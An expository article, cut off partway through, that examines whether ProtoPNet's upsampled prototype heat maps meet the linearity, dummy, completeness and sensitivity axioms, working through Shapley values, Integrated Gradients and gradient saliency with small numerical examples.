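# Do the heat maps of prototype networks satisfy the Shapley axioms? Linearity, dummy, completeness and sensitivity in image explanation

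## What is a prototype network, and what does its heat map claim to show?

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of images from its training set. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Given a picture of a bird, ProtoPNet returns a species, several training images whose heads or wings resemble the bird's, a score for the strength of each resemblance, and a heat map over the picture to mark where the resemblance lies. Chen and colleagues argued that ornithologists and physicians explain difficult identifications in much the same way. Other researchers have since used the design for medical tasks such as reading chest X-rays and diagnosing dementia.

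Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) argued in *Keep the Faith* that ProtoPNet's heat maps break axioms rooted in cooperative game theory (linearity, dummy, completeness and sensitivity) that a fair division of credit among pixels should satisfy. Their argument depends on details of what the network computes and how the heat map is produced from it.

### Images, layers and receptive fields

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that maps this grid to one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

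Convolutional layers do most of the computation in these networks. A convolutional layer slides a small window, typically three positions by three, across its input. At each stop it multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every stop, so a layer that responds to a certain edge in one corner of the image responds to it everywhere else. Between the convolutional layers, pooling steps shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After many layers, the result is a coarse grid called the latent feature map, in which every position holds a long vector of numbers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the map often has only 7 by 7 positions, so each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels when the map is laid over the image.

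That block is a drawing convention. The pixels that can affect a latent position make up its receptive field, which is usually much larger than the block. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one three-by-three layer and 5 by 5 after two, and pooling makes it grow faster. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that most encoders in earlier work on ProtoPNet and its successors had a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. The smallest was 70%, for VGG-19.

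A receptive field only limits which pixels can affect a latent position, though. Even if every pixel can affect it, the position could still take nearly all of its value from the pixels beneath it. How much a position relies on those pixels seems to vary with the network. *FAME* (2026), which applies its own attribution method to face recognition, found that positions in a shallower network drew on fairly fixed local areas. In two deeper networks, positions at the top of the grid drew on the middle of the face.

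An attribution map is a grid of numbers, one per image pixel, that is supposed to show how much each pixel contributed to a chosen output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two common methods. One takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, so the map is brightest where a small change would move the score most. The other, Grad-CAM, builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer and then upsamples it (enlarges it by interpolation) to image size. ProtoPNet's heat map is also a coarse map enlarged to image size.

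Measuring a pixel's contribution means comparing its presence with its absence, but a network that requires a number for every pixel has no direct way to represent absence. Many attribution methods therefore fill in absent pixels with values from a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. Wolf and colleagues measure the effect of a set of pixels by replacing all the others with a baseline value, whereas ProtoPNet's own heat map uses no baseline.

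### From the image to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with an encoder, the convolutional part of a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs. Two 1×1 convolutional layers follow. They recombine the numbers at each position without mixing in neighbouring positions, so the receptive field stays the same. The second layer ends with a function that maps every number to between 0 and 1.

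Next comes the comparison. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the latent feature map (128 numbers in a typical configuration), and the network learns it in training. The code of Chen and colleagues learns ten prototypes per class, according to Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species. For a prototype p and the vector z at one latent position, the network computes the squared distance

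d = (p₁ − z₁)² + (p₂ − z₂)² + … + (p_L − z_L)²

where L is the length of the vectors. It then turns the distance into a similarity with a logarithm:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. At a large distance, s is close to 0, and at distance zero it reaches its maximum of log(1/ε). Chen and colleagues also wrote the formula as log(1 + 1/(d + ε)), which differs only by an extra ε in the numerator.

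The curve is very steep near that ceiling. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototype with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched another with 4.392. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances are about 0.0014 and 0.012. The wing's squared distance is almost nine times the head's, yet its similarity is only about a third lower.

Doing this at every latent position gives a grid of similarities called the similarity map. The network keeps only the highest value in the map, called the similarity score. Because similarity falls as distance grows, this value comes from the position closest to the prototype. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies each prototype's similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. A last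 round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments of the form "this is one species because it is not another".

Prototypes start as abstract vectors that don't correspond to any image. The first stage of training adjusts them together with the encoder, using two penalties besides the usual one for wrong answers. One draws at least one position in every training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the other keeps positions away from the prototypes of other classes. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from any training image of its class, a step called projection. Each prototype is now identical to the latent vector at a known position in a known training image. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it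 doesn't change any correct prediction that has a wide enough margin.

Projection justifies the designers' claim that this bird looks like that one. But it gives only a latent vector and a grid position, so someone still has to decide which pixels of the training photograph to show.

### A small worked case

Suppose the latent feature map has only 2 by 2 positions, there are two classes, warbler and wren, and ε is 0.0001. For one of the warbler prototypes the network finds these distances:

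| Latent position | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.1 | 2.397 |
| Top right | 1.0 | 0.693 |
| Bottom left | 3.0 | 0.288 |
| Bottom right | 4.0 | 0.223 |

The similarity score of this prototype is 2.397. Let a second warbler prototype have a smallest distance of 0.5, hence a score of 1.098, and let the only wren prototype have a smallest distance of 1.0, hence 0.693. With the starting weights, the class scores are

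warbler: 2.397 + 1.098 − 0.5 × 0.693 = 3.15

wren: 0.693 − 0.5 × (2.397 + 1.098) = −1.05

and the softmax gives the warbler a probability of about 98.5%.

Three of the four similarities in the table did not affect this result. If the top-right distance fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the similarity there would rise from 0.693 to 1.791, but both class scores would stay the same.

### Making the picture

The heat map is made from the whole similarity map, before the network takes the maximum. Software enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph in colour. In the worked case, stretching the two values in the top row to four pixels by linear interpolation gives 2.397, 1.829, 1.261 and 0.693. The network computed only the first and last of these values, and the interpolation added the middle two.

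In practice the step is far bigger, from 49 values to 50,176 pixels, or 1,024 pixels for each value. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any smooth gradient in the overlay is probably an artefact of upscaling. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* adds that the smoothness leads non-experts to believe that each pixel has its own estimated value.

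Accounts of the procedure differ in small ways. Most give cubic interpolation, but *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives bilinear, which mainly changes the smoothness of the picture. Wolf and colleagues describe a map in which each distance is subtracted from the largest possible one, and mention in a footnote that the original used the logarithm. Both versions rank the latent positions in the same order, but they can look quite different. If the largest possible distance in the worked case were 4, subtraction would make the top-right position 77% as bright as the top-left one, compared with 29% for the logarithm.

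To show a prototype as a small picture, the software also crops the image. Chen and colleagues define the crop as the smallest rectangle around all pixels whose value in the enlarged map is at least the 95th percentile of that map. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) also report the 95th percentile in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, but *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) says Chen and colleagues used the 90th.

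The network does not determine this percentile, and *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) used the 99.9th for mammograms. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the 95th percentile leaves about 2,500 pixels, the area of two and a half latent positions. The 90th leaves about 5,000 pixels and the 99.9th about 50. Because the threshold is relative to each map, roughly the same number of pixels pass it whether the match is very good or very poor.

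The same steps produce the picture of the prototype, with its source photograph as the input. Both halves of "this looks like that" therefore depend on upsampling, and an error in the method can affect the training patch as well as the test patch. Xu-Darme and colleagues also noticed that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but doesn't use it.

Later networks changed how they measure similarity to a prototype more than how they draw the heat map. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) surveys about ten designs. Several replace squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, and others treat a prototype as a probability distribution. Nearly all of them still take a maximum over positions. ProtoPool and PIP-Net, two well-known successors, also kept the upscaling method (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, *Comprehensive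 Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, 2025). ProtoTree, which replaces the linear layer with a decision tree, also enlarges the map but first sets every position except the best one to zero.

### What the bright pixels are supposed to mean

Chen and colleagues present the heat map as identifying the part of the image most similar to the prototype. They also make a causal claim, that the network "is looking at this region of input because this region is similar" to the prototypical example. The claim to test is therefore that the bright pixels are the ones that produced the similarity score.

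On a more modest reading, the map only shows which latent position matched best. That reading is correct almost by construction, apart from interpolation error. But most viewers who see a photograph with a box around the bird's head probably conclude that the head drove the score.

The designers also had reason to want the stronger reading. They distinguished ProtoPNet from methods that explain a network after it has been trained, arguing that ProtoPNet's explanations are used in the classification. The network does use the similarity map to classify, but not the enlarged version shown as a heat map, so the class scores would be the same without the enlargement. Schlinge and colleagues treat the visualisation as a separate, post-hoc component and chose a different visualisation method for their own evaluation.

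The enlargement assumes that each latent position lies over the pixels that determine its value. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that nothing guarantees this alignment in a network's deep layers.

Even a perfectly placed heat map shows only where an image matches a prototype, not which visual properties make it match. Nauta and colleagues discuss a prototype from the spotted catbird, a greenish bird, that scored highly on a patch of another colour from a different species. They altered the hue, texture, contrast, saturation and shape of the image one at a time and measured how the similarity score changed. The dotted texture, contrast and shape mattered, but hue did not.

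ProtoPNet offers explanations at two levels, and the case against the heat map affects them unequally. The first explains the class score in terms of prototypes. In the worked case, the three prototypes contributed 2.397, 1.098 and −0.347 to the warbler's score, which is the sum of these numbers because the last layer only adds them. Each contribution is the product of a weight and a similarity. Bontempelli and colleagues call this product the prototype's relevance and distinguish it from the attribution map. Wolf and colleagues consider this level sound, except for an objection to the logarithm.

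The other explanation accounts for a similarity score in terms of pixels. The network computes the score of 2.397 from the photograph through many non-linear layers, so there is no ready-made sum of pixel contributions to read off. The heat map takes the place of that sum, and most of the axioms apply to this explanation.

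## What do the four axioms say, and where do they come from?

The axioms began as conditions for dividing money. In a cooperative game, several players earn a sum together and have to share it, though some contribute more than others. Researchers who explain neural networks treat the network's output as the sum and the pixels as the players.

### Sharing what a group earns

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v. For every subset S of the players, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount those players could earn without the rest. The empty coalition earns nothing. In an example from the lecture notes *The Shapley value*, three players each earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120.

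To share the 120, the players could join one at a time, and each could receive the amount they add to the earnings, called their marginal contribution. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, they receive 0, 90 and 30. In the order 3, 2, 1, player 1 receives 50, player 2 receives 70 and player 3 receives nothing. The shares depend on the order, and nothing in the game favours one order over another.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in his 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*, is the average over all orders. Three players can join in six orders, and the averages here are 45, 40 and 35. The general formula for player i is

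φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can line up in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

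### Why only one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms

Shapley justified this value by axioms. Textbooks now usually list four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N), the earnings of the whole group.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same payment.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games v and w, each player's payment in the combined game v + w is the sum of the payments in v and in w.

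According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, Shapley needed only three axioms. His efficiency axiom applied to every coalition T for which players outside T never change what a coalition earns. It required the members of T to share T's earnings, v(T), among themselves. Adding a player who contributes nothing to T leaves v(T) unchanged, so that player's payment must be zero, and the null-player axiom follows.

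The Shapley value is the only payment rule that satisfies these axioms for every game, as Shapley proved in 1953. Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, gives a short proof. It uses unanimity games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of a fixed team T, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prize is α instead of 1. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal payments, and by efficiency the payments add up to α. Each member of T must therefore get α divided by the size of T.

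Every game is a sum of unanimity games with suitable prizes. A team's prize is whatever it earns beyond the prizes of all the smaller teams inside it, so the prizes are calculated from the smallest teams upwards. In the three-player example, the pairs have prizes of 90, 80 and 70. These add up to 240, but the whole group earns only 120, so the team of all three has a prize of −120. Player 1 gets half of 90, half of 80 and a third of −120, which makes 45. Once the payments in the unanimity games are fixed, additivity fixes the payments in the full game, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over orders satisfies them. For instance, the marginal contributions in each order add up to v(N), so their averages do too.

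All of the axioms are needed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that for any two axioms in a three-axiom version, some other rule satisfies those two and breaks the third. Symmetry is the easiest to overlook. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) leaves it out, listing efficiency, the null-player condition and a monotonicity condition as enough to determine the value. Monotonicity requires that if a player adds at least as much in one game as in another, whoever else is present, it gets at least as much in the first game. But a rule that credits each player with what it adds when the players join in one fixed order satisfies all three conditions and isn't the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, used this counterexample against a similar earlier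 claim.

Additivity is harder to defend than the other axioms. According to the lecture notes, two games may interact when the same people play both, and the axiom ignores this. The objection is weaker for ProtoPNet, whose last layer adds up weighted similarity scores. It is less clear what an additive share means inside the encoder, where features are multiplied together and compete. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. The Shapley value of every feature is the output divided by d, whatever the feature's own value.

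### From players to pixels

A baseline image x′ turns a network F into a cooperative game. For a set S of pixels, let

v(S) = F(the image x, with every pixel outside S replaced by its value in x′)

Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley, and Wolf and colleagues use the same kind.

In this game the empty coalition is the baseline image, and its output is rarely zero. The Shapley values therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′). Wolf and colleagues describe the sum as equal to the prediction, although their equation includes the subtraction. Their description is true only if the baseline's output is zero. The subtraction matters for prototypes because a black baseline image also lies at some distance from each prototype. Attributions for a distance therefore add up to the photograph's distance minus the black image's distance.

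The axioms could now apply to two functions, the network F and the game v. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states separate sets of axioms for the two and examines when one set carries over to the other. With a baseline, they carry over well. If the network never uses a pixel, adding that pixel to a coalition never changes v, so its Shapley value is zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because a pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline also gets zero, even if the network relies heavily on its being black.

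With other definitions of v, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit. One popular choice defines v(S) as the average output over all training examples that agree with the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model with two features, a and b, that computes b² and ignores a. The training data consist mostly of the examples (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers, plus a very rare example (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output for (5, 5) is 25. Only the rare example has a = 5, so knowing a alone raises the average to 25. Knowing b alone does the same, so the two features split the difference of 22.5 equally, and a receives 11.25 although the model never uses it. Shapley values therefore satisfy the axioms for the game, but whether they also do so for the network depends on how the game represents absent features.

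### The axioms for a network

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) states the axioms directly for a network F, an input x and a baseline x′. Much of the difficulty in comparing papers comes from the names of the axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Efficiency, local accuracy |
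| Dummy | A pixel that never changes F, whatever the other pixels are, gets zero | Sensitivity(b), null player, nullity, missingness |
| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | Additivity, when a = b = 1 |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one pixel only and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that pixel gets a nonzero attribution | Sensitivity(a) |

The two kinds of sensitivity are easy to confuse. Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero value for a feature that affects the output, and sensitivity(b) requires zero for one that doesn't. "Dummy" is also ambiguous. In the lecture notes on the Shapley value, a dummy player adds the same amount to every coalition and receives that amount, which need not be zero.

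Sundararajan and colleagues used two more axioms. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate how a method can break this axiom with a network that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Shapley values computed for the whole network are 1/3 for each input. If a method instead divides the credit step by step through the layers, x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first. They get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, although the product is the same.

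The other axiom is symmetry. If swapping two pixels never changes F, and the two pixels have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. Wolf and colleagues leave out the condition about equal values, which makes the axiom too strong. If F is x₁ + x₂, with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, their version requires equal attributions because swapping the inputs doesn't change F. But linearity, dummy and completeness together require attributions of 3 and 1.

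### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method of their own, Integrated Gradients. It fades the picture in from the baseline to the input along a straight line, so that with a black baseline every pixel brightens at the same relative pace. At each moment, the gradient of F with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel alone changed. The method adds up these rates over the whole fade and multiplies the total by how far the pixel moved:

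IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. Shapley values take far more computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players, and adding them in just one order requires 10,000 runs of the network.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that three of the axioms follow almost immediately from the definition of integrated gradients. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their gradients. Dummy holds because, if F never depends on a pixel, its gradient with respect to that pixel is zero everywhere. Completeness holds because the contributions of all pixels at time t add up to the rate at which the output is changing,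 and integrating that rate over time gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′).

This argument requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the line, but it may not exist when a network takes a maximum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The two values are equal along the whole line, so the maximum has no gradient there. ProtoPNet also takes a maximum, over latent positions, but exact ties over a whole stretch of the line should be rare.

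Integrated Gradients also comes from the theory of sharing costs and earnings. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually, as a model of mass markets. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, explains the result through finite games. When a smooth game has very many small players, those who arrive before any given player are almost always a fair sample of all players. A player's average marginal contribution is then close to the rate of change along the diagonal, where the same fraction of every type of player is present, and this diagonal is the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses.

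Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to Integrated Gradients for a network's inputs by dividing every feature into m small steps and treating each step as a separate player. A coalition can then contain a pixel at half brightness, whereas the ordinary Shapley value switches each pixel on all at once. If F is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a pixel's steps approaches the pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution as m grows.

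### Four pixels, two answers

A tiny image shows how far apart the two methods can be. Suppose it has four grey pixels, the network's score is

F = max(x₁x₂, 0.4x₃)

and the network ignores x₄. All pixels are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, so there is a score of 1 to divide. The score has two routes. One requires both x₁ and x₂ and reaches 1, and the other requires only x₃ and reaches 0.4.

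Pixel x₄ adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so we can compute the Shapley values from only the six orders of the other three pixels. Each row of the table gives the marginal contributions in one order.

| Order of joining | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
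| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.267 |

With x₄ included, the Shapley values are (0.367, 0.367, 0.267, 0).

For Integrated Gradients, all pixels have the value t at time t, so the values of the two routes are t² and 0.4t. The second is larger until t = 0.4. During that time only x₃ has a nonzero gradient, 0.4, so its attribution is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After that the product is larger, and the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t. Integrating this from 0.4 to 1 gives x₁ an attribution of (1 − 0.16)/2 = 0.42, and by symmetry x₂ gets the same. The attributions are (0.42, 0.42, 0.16, 0).

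Both sets of numbers add up to 1 and assign zero to the unused pixel, and both methods satisfy linearity and sensitivity for every network on which they are defined. But the Shapley value of x₃ is two thirds larger than its Integrated Gradients value. Splitting every pixel into two half-steps and recomputing the Shapley values gives (0.397, 0.397, 0.207, 0), which is already closer to Integrated Gradients.

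Both methods give x₃ some credit even though its route does not produce the maximum. Dimming x₃ slightly in the actual image, or even switching it off, would leave the score at 1. The attribution is positive because both methods compare the image with the baseline and pass through intermediate images in which x₃ determines the score. ProtoPNet's similarity score is also a maximum over positions, so an attribution method can satisfy every axiom and still give credit to parts of a photograph that do not produce the maximum.

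The four axioms in the table also allow much stranger answers. A method that always adds the pixels in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ would return (0, 1, 0, 0) here. It would be linear and complete, give zero to unused pixels and pass the sensitivity test. But it would give x₂ all the credit for a product to which x₁ contributes just as much.

### What makes each method unique

Shapley's theorem gives a unique attribution under two conditions. The attribution must depend only on the game v, meaning the outputs when each pixel is either fully present or fully absent, and it must give equal credit to pixels that add the same amount to every coalition.

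Integrated Gradients fails the first condition because it also uses the outputs at intermediate pixel values. Suppose the score in the example were max(x₁x₂, 0.4x₃²). Squaring x₃ changes nothing when every pixel is 0 or 1, so the game and the Shapley values stay the same. But on the straight line, the routes are now worth t² and 0.4t², and the first is larger whenever t > 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and x₃ no longer gets any credit.

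Integrated Gradients can also break symmetry over coalitions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare it with the Shapley value on a product in which one input is raised to the power of 100 and the other to the power of 1. With inputs of 1 and a baseline of zero, the product is zero if either input is at its baseline, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to the first and 1/101 to the second. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, since swapping the inputs changes the function.

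Singling out Integrated Gradients requires restricting the kind of method. A path method follows a route from baseline to input and credits each pixel with the change in output caused by that pixel's movement. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line. Switching the pixels from baseline to input one at a time, in a fixed order, follows a path along the edges of a cube, and the Shapley value is the average over all n! such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that among path methods only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley value also meets all these conditions if averages over several paths are allowed.

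Neither step was correct as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the first relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a pixel brightens, so attributions can be negative, which allows methods that the theorem excluded. They repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which states that if no pixel lowers the output as it moves from its baseline towards its input value, no pixel may get a negative attribution. For smooth networks, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no pixel reverses direction.

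Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas had shown that the second step also fails, because a path can follow the straight line whenever the symmetry axiom applies and leave it in other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed this by requiring that attributions not depend on an input's units or zero point, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. With this requirement, Integrated Gradients is the only method that preserves symmetry among those that use a single path without reversals.

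Sundararajan and Najmi also noted that infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry once inputs can vary continuously, and they looked for another axiom to decide between them. One candidate for singling out Integrated Gradients is proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For the cube of x₁ + x₂, with inputs 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs. The Shapley values, 170 and 46, are not in that ratio. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same flaw in this uniqueness proof as in the earlier one, and the 2023 paper again repaired it with non-decreasing positivity.

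These extra axioms come from economics, and none is obviously right for pixels. Proportionality makes sense for investors in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for a model's inputs. The alternatives are also hard to rank by intuition. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function with inputs 5 and 1, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.) *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that even Shapley's original axioms, taken together, are often too restrictive for explaining models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed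 about a hundred works on such methods and concluded that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep.

### Is sensitivity a separate axiom?

Sundararajan and colleagues regarded sensitivity as a weaker form of completeness. Suppose the input and the baseline differ only in pixel i, and the network's outputs for them differ. By completeness, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If all the unchanged pixels get zero, pixel i must get the entire difference, so its attribution is nonzero, as sensitivity requires.

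The second "if" is essential, as Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out. Integrated Gradients meets this condition because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for an unchanged pixel. Shapley values with a baseline meet it because replacing a pixel with an identical one changes nothing. But completeness, dummy and linearity don't guarantee it, even together.

A path method can fail sensitivity when its path doubles back. Let F = x₁(1 − x₂), with input (1, 0) and baseline (0, 0), so that only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. The path first raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally lowers x₂ back to 0. The output stays at 0 while x₁ rises, because x₂ is 1, and changes only in the last step, so the attributions are (0, 1). They are complete, and every path method satisfies linearity and dummy, but sensitivity fails because x₁ has zero attribution even though it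 is the only feature that differs.

Sensitivity is therefore an additional condition in general, but completeness implies it for any method that assigns zero to unchanged pixels. Sensitivity doesn't imply completeness even for these methods, since a method can give every relevant pixel some credit and still get the total wrong.

All of this requires the two images to differ in one pixel only. Wolf and colleagues state the sensitivity axiom more loosely, saying that a feature's attribution should not be zero if its value and the prediction both change. Applied literally to images that differ in many pixels, this contradicts the dummy axiom. In the four-pixel example, x₄ and the score both go from 0 to 1, so x₄ would need a nonzero attribution. But the network ignores x₄, so dummy requires its attribution to be zero. No method could satisfy both axioms, including Shapley values, which Wolf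 and colleagues recommend as satisfying every axiom.

Sarpong and Commey use a milder shorthand, in which a feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero attribution. This no longer conflicts with dummy, but Shapley values can still violate it. Take F = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₁x₂, with both inputs 1 and a baseline of zero. Switching on x₂ raises the output by 0.5 if x₁ is off and lowers it by 0.5 if x₁ is on. The two effects cancel, so x₂ has a Shapley value of zero even though it changes the output in both cases.

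Wolf and colleagues presumably meant the one-pixel version, which they take from Sundararajan and colleagues and which Shapley values do satisfy. It is harder to show that a heat map violates this version, because a counterexample needs two images that differ in a single pixel and produce different outputs. An ordinary photograph differs from a black baseline almost everywhere, so finding a pixel in it with zero attribution doesn't establish a violation, even if the network uses that pixel.

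## Which common saliency methods fail the axioms, and why?

Wolf and colleagues argue for Shapley values partly by ruling out the alternatives. They say gradient-based methods break either sensitivity or implementation invariance, while activation-based methods typically break sensitivity, completeness or both. Sarpong and Commey give more detail in a matrix of 27 methods against nine axioms.

An axiom must hold for every network, so one small network is enough to show that a method fails it. Several entries in the matrix fail this kind of test.

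### Gradients

A gradient map gives each pixel the attribution

φᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

often as an absolute value. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate its main weakness with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a very common non-linear step in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises with x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature that changed, sensitivity requires it to have a nonzero attribution. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and using it as the attribution violates sensitivity.

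Researchers call this flattening saturation. In one remark, Sarpong and Commey cite raw gradients as a method that satisfies sensitivity, but their matrix lists raw gradients as violating it, which the example confirms.

Saturation can do almost as much harm without violating sensitivity, which forbids only an attribution of exactly zero. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Using this gradient as the attribution violates completeness, which requires attributions to add up to the full change in output.

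Prototype networks have a similar problem, because a squared distance such as (x − p)² is flat at x = p, where the match is perfect. After projection, each prototype lies at distance zero from its source photograph, so the gradient with respect to every pixel of that photograph is zero and a gradient map would be blank.

Gradients satisfy dummy for the same reason as Integrated Gradients. They also satisfy linearity, but only if they keep their signs. The functions x and −x each have an absolute gradient of 1, but the gradient of their sum is 0, not 2. Sarpong and Commey define the saliency map both with and without the absolute value and say that both versions satisfy linearity.

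SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. In the saturated example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the input below 1 about 16% of the time, so the attribution becomes about 0.16 instead of 0. But positive and negative gradients can still cancel. For F = x² at x = 0 with a baseline of 1, the output changes by 1, but the average gradient is zero because both signs are equally likely. Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation and restores sensitivity but breaks linearity, and neither version satisfies completeness.

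### Gradient times input, and the constants in a network

A gradient is a rate of change, so adding up gradients over pixels doesn't give an amount of output. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value does give an amount:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

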